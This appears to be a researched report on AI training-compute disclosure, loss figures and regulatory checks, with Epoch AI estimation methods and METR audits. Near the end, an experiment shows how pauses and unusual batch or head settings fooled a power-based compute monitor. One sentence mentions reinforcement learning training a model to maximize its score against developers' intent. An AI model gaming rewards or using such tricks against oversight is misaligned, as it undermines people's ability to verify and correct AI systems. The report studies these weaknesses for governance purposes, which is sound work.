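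After the statement, Anthropic had to clarify on social media that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the blogger backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform*. The statement sets a ceiling only for "most" of Anthropic's models. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on that post, pointed out that the company's largest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, could still have used more. The outside guesses for Mythos, all well above 10^26, may therefore be right. Anthropic has not given a total for any of its models.

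The ceiling still matters for policy. California's SB 53 applies from 10^26 FLOP of training compute, and Anthropic supported the bill but called that threshold a starting point. McCandlish now warns that a rule based only on 10^26 could miss capable models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. Anthropic expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most competitors because it believes it trains more efficiently, though it admits it can't see their data.

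backslashN drew a gloomier conclusion. Many proposals for an international agreement on AI depend on monitoring the largest computing clusters. If a frontier model needs less than 10^26 FLOP, a smaller cluster that nobody monitors could train a dangerous one.

### OpenAI and Microsoft publish their loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI instead published how well its base models predict text. It gave each model's log-perplexity on the same set of the company's own code, which was not used in training. Log-perplexity is the average penalty per token for assigning the correct token a low probability. With natural logarithms, the usual convention, a value of 0.91 means that the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of about 40 percent, and 0.76 means about 47 percent.

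OpenAI wrote that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but it considered shared safety measures more urgent. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits, based on loss and other measurements, until they can monitor AI behaviour better. He expects further major capabilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70.

Soon afterward, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for a model called MAI-2 Base. He put this in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mowshowitz quotes Suleyman as saying the numbers are comparable because OpenAI gave Microsoft permission to use its test data and both companies split text into tokens in the same way.

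Most pairs of companies can't make that comparison. Suppose one model splits a 1,000-byte file into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, and another splits it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 1.10. The second model has a higher loss per token, but its total loss over the file is 220, against 225 for the first, so it predicts the file slightly better. Suleyman suggests reporting bits per byte instead, which removes this problem by dividing the total loss by the length of the file. Companies would still need test data that all of them could use and none had trained on.

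Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called OpenAI's post a valuable contribution and loss an excellent research tool, but objected to basing a limit on loss. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and was the lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper. His main evidence is a comparison of loss with the AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many capability tests. The figures below for OpenAI's models come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

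| Model | Log-perplexity | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Reinforcement learning made o3 more capable without lowering its pretraining loss. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost identical loss, but their AECI scores are 130, 133 and 140. The equal figures for GPT-4o and o1 also support Epoch AI's guess that OpenAI built one on the other. Kaplan adds that developers could manipulate loss if rules depended on it, and that a limit on pretraining alone might lead them to use more reinforcement learning, where badly designed tasks can train a model to maximize its score instead of doing what its developers want.

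### What METR found in OpenAI's data

Two days after OpenAI's post, the evaluation group METR published an analysis of it, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The analysis fitted two straight lines to the figures for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, leaving out an unreleased one. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

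The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the bend might be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. He also mentions a concern that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for that.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, accepts the figures but offers an ordinary explanation. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing capacity in a few months. OpenAI gives a partly similar account, attributing the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and compute and only in smaller part to automation.

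Outsiders can't tell from loss figures alone whether a model improved because of more compute or better methods. The 2020 scaling-law paper found that loss falls roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05. If that relationship held for OpenAI's test data, going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 37 times as much compute with unchanged methods, but could take far less with better algorithms. A one-off increase in compute and a lasting improvement in research would produce the same drop on the chart but lead to very different forecasts. If OpenAI had published training compute next to each loss figure, outsiders could at least have begun to separate the two.

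### METR's study of Anthropic

METR had much better access at Anthropic, but the public can see less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR saw training-compute metrics for many areas of work, test scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic improvements, and staff surveys, and it interviewed about 15 employees. In a few cases, Anthropic declined to share information it considered too sensitive. Mowshowitz quotes METR's description of this access at length.

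METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Progress on the AECI since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup.

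Compute can contribute to progress without explaining why progress sped up. If a company's training compute has always grown fivefold a year and still does, it contributes about as much to each year's progress as before, so if yearly progress has doubled, the extra must come from somewhere else. METR thought that most of the extra progress probably came from using AI in research, with significant uncertainty. McCandlish's later statement about algorithms is consistent with this, but it comes from the company METR was studying, so it adds little independent support.

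Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It submitted about 100 pages. Readers of the public version can't check the finding about compute because they can't see how fast Anthropic's training compute grew.

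McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially sensitive and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but preferred a censored report to none. He wants Congress to demand the full version.

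### Reasons for withholding

Many different designs give the same operation count, which weakens the fear that competitors could reconstruct a model from it. Competitors learn more by comparing the count with what the model can do. Suppose a company discloses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for a model about as good as one that took its rival 3 × 10^26. The rival now knows that it could save almost three-quarters of its compute and that a search for better methods is likely to succeed, though it doesn't know what those methods are.

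McCandlish's December statement probably did Anthropic some harm of this kind. He admitted that disclosing the information would hurt the company competitively, but thought the subject had become too important to keep it secret. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes on loss figures, argues that the figures can't be very sensitive if OpenAI is willing to publish them. That goes a little too far, because OpenAI acknowledged that publishing does some harm, and the harm may be greater for a company whose main advantage is efficiency. Still, three competing developers have now decided that they could accept it.

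McCandlish's "roadmap" argument is strongest for detailed evidence about research methods and much weaker for a single operation count, which contains no instructions. A breakdown of that count falls in between. If a leading developer disclosed that reinforcement learning took half of a model's compute, competitors would learn that the developer had found it worthwhile to use that much compute there. But the breakdown is also what a regulator most needs to check that a total follows the rules.

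Another objection is that totals mislead because companies count differently. The same model can come to 9 × 10^24 FLOP under the Forum's brief and 3.6 × 10^25 if the developer counts everything. This is a good reason not to rank models by totals alone, but developers can address it by publishing their counting rule with the total. One more clause in Anthropic's statement could have answered the question it raised about reinforcement learning. Readers could compare Microsoft's loss figure with OpenAI's because Suleyman explained how Microsoft had measured it.

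Publicly traded companies also have legal reasons for caution. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, and Mowshowitz expected it to publish no loss figures before 14 December, when the restricted period after the offering would end. He was also thinking of Section 11 of the US Securities Act, which lets investors sue over false or misleading statements and omissions in offering documents. An investor might ask why an important number was missing from those documents, and then challenge every choice that went into calculating it.

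Ten days before that date, Anthropic published its loss curve and the statement about 10^26 FLOP, so the restrictions evidently did not prevent all disclosure. Microsoft has been listed for decades and published its figure within days of OpenAI's. The risk of a lawsuit may still affect how companies disclose. A lawyer would probably prefer "most models took less than 10^26" to a precise total that later turns out to be 20 percent too low.

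### Reasons for publishing

To judge an experiment's result, scientists need to know how much compute it used. If a new training method beats an old one but used three times as many operations, the improvement may come from the extra compute. In *Please Report Your Compute* (2023), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues argued for routine reporting and found that award-winning AI papers from 2021 did not report theirs. Commercial secrecy explains only part of this omission, since the field usually rewards openness and some researchers had no habit of reporting compute.

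Published compute totals also help people judge whether a law covers the right models. Legislators in California and New York had few such totals to work from when they chose a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Anyone who relied on the high outside estimates for Claude would have expected that threshold to cover more of Anthropic's models than it does. Companies that modify another developer's model also need to know how much compute the original took, because the EU's one-third rule depends on it.

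Forecasters have the same problem, because developers publish so few totals that much of what forecasters know about the growth of training compute comes from outside estimates. If the estimates for an important company are several times too high, a trend fitted to them may be wrong, and so may any conclusion about how much recent progress came from better algorithms. McCandlish made this point when he argued that compute tracks the advance of the frontier less closely than people expect.

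Compute can also help estimate energy use. AI21's 2024 disclosure put the electricity for 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP at between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours. At the same rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take between 95 million and 127 million kilowatt-hours, although newer chips use less energy per operation. Carbon emissions are much harder to infer. AI21 gave a range of 2 to 300 tonnes, presumably because emissions depend heavily on how the electricity was generated. A company that wants to account for its emissions therefore has to publish more than an operation count.

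Publication could also harm the public. Developers might treat published numbers as targets and compete to report the largest run or the lowest loss. Kaplan warned about manipulation of loss, but the warning applies equally to compute once a rule depends on the total.

### Ranges, delays and auditors

A company could publish its training compute as a range. Bands beginning at 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP would show which of the main legal thresholds a model had crossed without revealing its exact efficiency. They would be too wide for most forecasting, because a tenfold band covers about 17 months of growth in frontier training compute. They would help customers only a little. A customer modifying a model in the band from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP could safely assume the lower figure and add up to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP of its own training without becoming a provider under the EU's rule. That is ten times the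 amount allowed when the original figure is unknown, but if the model had really taken 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, the customer would be giving up more than three-quarters of its true allowance.

Delayed publication protects a company while the information is most valuable to competitors. At the current growth rate, a frontier model's training compute is about a fifth of what the newest models use a year later. A delay would matter little to historians and scientists, but it would seriously hinder people trying to detect a sudden change. With a one-year delay, METR would not have seen the first evidence of the February 2026 bend in OpenAI's loss figures until February 2027.

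Confidential reports avoid that delay for the government. The EU already requires them for models above 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can ask questions that a company would not answer in public. But everyone else has to trust the Commission to notice errors. Customers, researchers and other governments get no figure to work with, so a legislature outside the EU can't use the reports to judge whether its own threshold makes sense.

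An outside auditor can turn confidential data into a public conclusion. For example, the public learned something important from METR's finding about compute at Anthropic, though METR revealed no operation counts. METR had taken a similar approach in its earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic gave the evaluators both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so they knew what readers were missing. It also told them how much effective compute, which adjusts for better algorithms, had grown between models. METR could then comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

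The value of this arrangement depends heavily on its terms. Anthropic chose to invite METR, decided what to withhold and had the final say over what METR could publish. METR reported that its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, which suggests that an auditor with less access could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants US law to require more than this. His essay of 30 November 2026 proposes compulsory testing and audits by government agencies or licensed independent organisations, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The essay also calls for evaluators who work inside each company with the same access as employees. They could compare a reported total with the training logs and check which work the developer had left out. The developer could then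 publish only a range and its counting rule, and the evaluators could state publicly whether the full figure was consistent with both.

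## How outsiders estimate and check undisclosed figures

Most public compute figures for closed models are outsiders' estimates, based on press reports, executives' remarks, chip counts and test scores. Someone checking a figure that a developer has declared already has a number to test, but has to consider that the developer may have made a mistake or lied.

### Epoch AI's order of evidence

If a developer has published a model's total training compute, Epoch AI enters that figure in its database. If not, Epoch AI prefers to calculate the number of operations from the number of parameters and training tokens, and otherwise estimates it from the chips used and the training time. When those details are missing too, it bases its estimate on spending, benchmark scores or a comparison with similar models. The table shows how Epoch AI used each kind of evidence in its list of models above 10^25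 FLOP.

| Evidence | Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's published total | Inflection-2 | 1.0 × 10^25 | High-precision |
| Parameters and tokens | Doubao-pro (ByteDance) | 2.5 × 10^25 | High-precision |
| Chips and training time | GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low-precision |
| Training cost and a cloud company's prices | Mistral Large | 1.1 × 10^25 | Low-precision |
| Benchmark scores | Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10^25 | Low-precision |
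| Quality of output and company resources | Sora (OpenAI's video model) | Above 10^25 | Speculative |

Epoch AI often has to guess an input before it can use a formula. It may assume that Google trained a model on its own chips from that year, that a model from before 2019 used 32-bit numbers, or that a run achieved about the same utilisation as similar runs of its time. Its totals include the training of any base model the developer started from, but it records fine-tuning in a separate column, so its figure can be lower than the legal total for the same model.

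### Two estimates worked through

Anthropic has not published the total compute used to train Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it released in February 2025, but its comments suggested that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". Epoch AI used that cost to estimate training compute at 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26.

An estimator converts dollars to operations by dividing the cost by the hourly price of a chip, then multiplying the chip hours by peak speed and utilisation. For example, $30 million buys 15 million H100 hours at $2 each. At 40 percent utilisation and the 16-bit peak, they yield 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. In its study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI used prices from $1.50 to $3 an hour. Varying the price over that range, the cost from $20 million to $50 million and utilisation from 30 to 50 percent gives a range of 7 × 10^24 to 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP. This range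 is lower than Epoch AI's but about as wide.

The top of Epoch AI's estimated range is consistent with Anthropic's statement that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is not a 10^26 FLOP model. The bottom is only just above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the model probably exceeds the threshold, but its cost alone isn't enough to be certain.

Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100 hours, which would cost about $490 million to rent. It based this on what it knew about Grok 3 and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled up. To estimate the electricity used, Epoch AI took an H100's maximum draw of 0.7 kilowatts and multiplied it by 2.03 for other computing equipment, by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and by 0.75 because chips in training average about three-quarters of their maximum draw. The result is about 1.28 kilowatt-hours per chip hour, or roughly 310 million kilowatt-hours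 for the whole run.

The chip hours are a little hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's total of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The run would have needed 57 percent utilisation at the H100's 16-bit peak, above the 30 to 50 percent that Epoch AI considers typical, or 29 percent at the 8-bit peak. xAI may have used 8-bit arithmetic for much of the work, or one of the estimates may be wrong. Epoch AI says both are significantly uncertain because xAI's public statements are often vague.

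### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

When a developer discloses almost nothing about training, Epoch AI can estimate the model's training compute from its benchmark scores. It collects scores on many benchmarks for other models whose compute it knows. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute and finds the compute at which the curve reaches the model's score. Its final estimate is the median of these values.

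Better training methods produce higher scores from the same compute, so comparing a new model with older ones would overestimate its compute. Epoch AI therefore compared models from 2024 only with models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out models with known compute and estimating their compute from the rest. In the last three rows, it left out the whole Llama 3 family at once.

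| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ true |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 |

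The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.0. Two of the seven estimates were above 10^25 FLOP for models that used less than that. The largest error, for DeepSeek-V2, probably reflects efficient training, which the method counts as extra compute. Estimates for closed models from the best developers are likely to have the same problem.

Epoch AI doesn't infer training compute from benchmark scores for reasoning models, because these models also use a lot of compute on each answer. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI very likely used less compute for GPT-5's final training than for GPT-4.5's, even though GPT-5 is better at many useful tasks. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, new reinforcement learning techniques let a developer cut pretraining about tenfold without losing performance. Inferring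 compute from scores would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

### Confidence labels

Epoch AI's database has three confidence labels, each of which stands for a 90 percent interval.

- **Confident:** within a factor of 3. This covers published totals, and estimates where the only real guess is an ordinary utilisation rate.
- **Likely:** within a factor of 10. This covers estimates with further gaps, such as an unknown number format.
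- **Speculative:** within a factor of about 31. This covers estimates built mostly from plausible ranges for the chips and the training time.

Even when an estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP is labelled "confident", the true value could be anywhere from 6.7 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25, a range that includes the EU's threshold. The same label covers compute, parameters and dataset size, and reflects whichever is least certain, so a good compute estimate can carry a poor label if the dataset size is unknown.

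The list of models above 10^25 FLOP uses different labels from Epoch AI's guide, and the two sets don't correspond exactly. The guide gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate because the estimate relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and training time, but the list labels it low-precision.

Estimates for one model can also differ widely depending on the evidence used. The list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, based on benchmark scores. Epoch AI, in its article on GPT-5, put the cost of pretraining GPT-4.5 at around $200 million. At the FLOP per dollar it estimated for Grok 4, that would buy about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is three times the benchmark-based estimate and well above the American thresholds.

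Epoch AI placed 33 models above 10^25 FLOP. It thought another 22 were below that threshold but couldn't rule out that they were above it. A regulator could use such a list to decide which developers to question, but would have trouble using it to prove that a particular model had exceeded the threshold.

### Comparing estimates with later disclosures

The best test of an estimate would be to compare it with an exact total the developer published later, but there seems to be no clear example of this for a leading closed model. The nearest substitute is the test on left-out models. It may make estimates look more accurate than they are, because developers that publish their compute may train differently from those that don't.

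Partial disclosures allow weaker checks. Inflection AI reported that Inflection-2.5 used 40 percent of GPT-4's compute. Forty percent of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI instead recorded 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2.5, the published total for the earlier Inflection-2, because it doubted that a better model had used less compute. If that figure and the 40 percent are both accurate, GPT-4 took 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, about a fifth more than Epoch AI's estimate. The agreement is encouraging, although Inflection AI presumably had to estimate GPT-4's compute too.

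In December 2026, Anthropic said that outsiders tend to guess too high, which suggests a bias in their estimates. The benchmark method would overestimate the compute used by an efficient developer. But Anthropic gave no totals, so nobody can calculate how large the error was for any particular model.

### Guessing Claude Mythos from Anthropic's chips

Greenblatt's guess for Claude Mythos in *My picture of the present in AI* uses even less information about the model itself. He wrote the post just before Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. His first figure, which he presented as speculation, was about 10^27 FLOP, based on the company's overall supply of compute.

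His later calculation, which lowered the guess, starts with Amazon's Rainier data centre. It had about 500,000 Trainium2 chips in November 2025, which could perform about 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP a month at their 8-bit peak. Three months on a third of the chips, at 30 percent utilisation, gives:

(1.7 × 10^27) × 3 × 1/3 × 0.3 ≈ 5 × 10^26 FLOP

Outsiders had observed only the number of chips and their speed. The length of the run, the share of the data centre used and the utilisation are guesses, and an error in any of them changes the estimate in proportion. The total would be 10^27 again if Anthropic had used two-thirds of the chips, and 2.5 × 10^26 if it had trained in a 16-bit format at half the speed.

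The commenter who defended the higher figure also checked whether a model could sensibly use that much compute. At 120 training tokens per parameter, 10^27 FLOP would suit a model with about 1.2 trillion active parameters. The commenter considered that plausible for a mixture-of-experts model with at least 5 to 10 trillion total parameters. So 10^27 FLOP is possible, but there is no public evidence that Mythos is that size.

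Even an exact count of a company's chips would be of little use for estimating the size of one training run. OpenAI has disclosed its computing capacity in electrical power: about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts the last figure to the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s by comparing chips' peak 8-bit speeds, a method described in its *AI Chip Users Documentation*. At 40 percent utilisation, that many chips could perform about 10^28 FLOP in 90 days, roughly 20 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. But OpenAI also uses its chips to serve customers and run experiments.

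### Checking a declared total

Developers may understate a model's compute to a regulator or not declare the model at all. Erben and colleagues discuss methods for both problems in their study for the Joint Research Centre.

The simplest check is to compare several estimates of the same training run. The developer submits one figure based on parameters and another based on chip hours, and the regulator looks for an implausible gap. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a difference of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance, because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. A developer could still understate its compute substantially without exceeding that limit. If its chip hours implied 3 × 10^25 FLOP and its declared token count implied 9 × 10^24, the estimates would differ by only a factor of 3.3, but the second would be below the EU's threshold.

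Electricity use can provide a third estimate of compute. Under Epoch AI's assumptions for Grok 4, each chip-hour uses 1.28 kilowatt-hours, so a regulator could divide a run's electricity use by that figure to get chip-hours, then multiply by chip speed and utilisation to get compute. The EU already requires developers to document known or estimated energy use. But a dishonest developer that supplies all three sets of numbers can make them agree, so the comparison mainly catches mistakes and careless lies.

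Cloud companies have records, outside the developer's control, of which chips a customer rented, for how long and how the network connected them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model architectures, using signals such as power and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested this on customers who were trying to disguise their work.

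Erben and colleagues point out that cloud records give only an upper bound on a training run, because the customer may have used some of the chips for other things. A customer can also split its work between several cloud companies. The records are less independent when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same business, as with xAI, which trained Grok 4 in its own data centre. About 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need help from other governments or voluntary cooperation.

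Inspectors could also repeat part of the training. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying international AI agreements, three of which include re-running declared work. In a typical version, the developer saves copies of the model throughout training. An inspector picks two consecutive copies, repeats the steps between them on the declared data, and checks whether the result matches the later copy closely enough. If 5 percent of the segments in a training log were false, checking 60 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

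Re-running part of the training is a much stronger test than comparing estimates, because the developer has to produce a series of saved copies of the model in which training each one actually yields the next. But it requires access to the model, the data and suitable chips. Repeating 1 percent of a run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP would take 4 × 10^23 FLOP, more than half of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 8B. Re-running also tests only the training that the developer declared, so an inspector could confirm every step of a student model's training without learning anything about an undeclared teacher model.

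### Finding undeclared runs

A regulator looking for undeclared training runs first has to know who has enough chips. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies to identify their largest customers, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. Regulators could also map large clusters using company announcements, chip makers' sales records and, as a last resort, satellite images.

Such a map would have gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has located facilities holding 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, but has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributes 1.12 million to China without identifying the owners. The other 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

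Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At 40 percent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in 29 days and 10^26 in less than ten months. A developer could therefore cross every major legal threshold in a data centre that satellites might miss.

Some methods can help with both declared and undeclared runs. A regulator could use benchmark scores to spot a model that seems too capable for its declared compute, but with an average error of 2.2, a mismatch would be grounds for asking questions, not proof. Employees could be a much better source because they may know about unreported runs. EU law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, but Erben and colleagues leave open whether that protection is enough.

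### Measuring operations from power use

A monitor attached to the chips could in principle estimate the number of operations without seeing the developer's code. One researcher tested this on two very small systems by measuring the energy a job used above the idle level, subtracting an allowance for moving data and running the rest of the machine, and dividing the remainder by the energy each operation takes. The researcher first calibrated the allowance and the energy per operation on jobs with known operation counts.

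The first system was an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, a single-board computer that draws at most 25 watts. The monitor recorded power and how often the memory controller was active. The researcher ran 26 imitation training jobs, which used a real transformer but random tokens, and kept the 21 in which the chip was busy at least 80 percent of the time. Across 200 random splits of these jobs into 14 for calibration and 7 for testing, the average error was 4.5 percent, but in 59 percent of the splits at least one job's estimate was off by more than 10 percent.

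The second system had two V100s joined by a fast link, and the monitor also recorded the traffic between them. The researcher ran 88 job configurations ten times each. Estimates from power alone had a median error of 12.9 percent, and using all three signals raised it to 15.1 percent. A small neural network trained on the signals reduced the error to 10.4 percent.

The researcher then tried to fool the monitor on the V100 system.

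| Attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| Three six-second pauses during a run | The monitor counted one run as four |
| Very short pauses after every step | The monitor still detected one run |
| Limiting the chips' power | Errors stayed within the normal range |
| Unusual numbers of attention heads | Large errors at the extremes |
| Unusually large batches | Large errors at the extremes |

The most effective strategy raised the median error to about 25 percent, and the estimate for the worst job was 41 percent too low. With that error, a run of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP would appear to be 9.4 × 10^24, just below the EU's threshold. The neural network was the most accurate estimator on undisguised jobs but also the easiest to fool. The researcher acted as both attacker and defender, so a separate team of attackers might find different weaknesses.

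Splitting a run with pauses is probably the easiest of these problems to fix, because a monitor could add up all the work on the same chips. Counting rules are a harder problem for energy measurements, because chips also use energy for recomputation. A monitor calibrated without recomputation could overestimate a total that excludes it by up to a third. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic would probably cause an underestimate, because each operation takes less energy. The V100 experiments used only 16-bit numbers and the Jetson experiments only 32-bit, so neither tested this.

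Both systems are much smaller and simpler than a frontier cluster. Even at full speed, two V100s would need more than 1,200 years to perform 10^25 operations, and xAI's cluster for Grok 4 had 100,000 times as many chips. Large clusters also have hardware failures, several layers of networking, and jobs that mix training with generation. The experiments show that power use provides useful information about operations in simple training jobs, but they give little indication of the size of the error for a frontier run.

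### No independent check in current law

In April 2026, Ansari reviewed the EU's AI Act, the rescinded US executive order and Britain's voluntary testing scheme. None had an independent technical way to confirm that reported training compute was accurate or that developers had disclosed all relevant runs. The EU and US rules relied on figures reported by the companies.

That still appears to be true in early December 2026. The Commission gained the power to fine developers in August and can demand their documents, but it has not announced any system for measuring compute itself. California's and New York's laws don't require a compute figure, so their regulators have no reported figure to check. METR saw compute records at Anthropic, but only because the company invited it.

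The methods closest to use rely on existing records. Ansari rates cloud billing data as ready now, and facility power meters as ready for detecting large clusters, though not for distinguishing AI training from other heavy computing. Chips that securely count their own operations would provide much stronger evidence. NVIDIA's H100 already has counters that track FLOP, but they are debugging tools that firmware can access, and a determined developer might tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Even if chip makers had started in April 2026, regulators could not have relied on such counters before late 2031.
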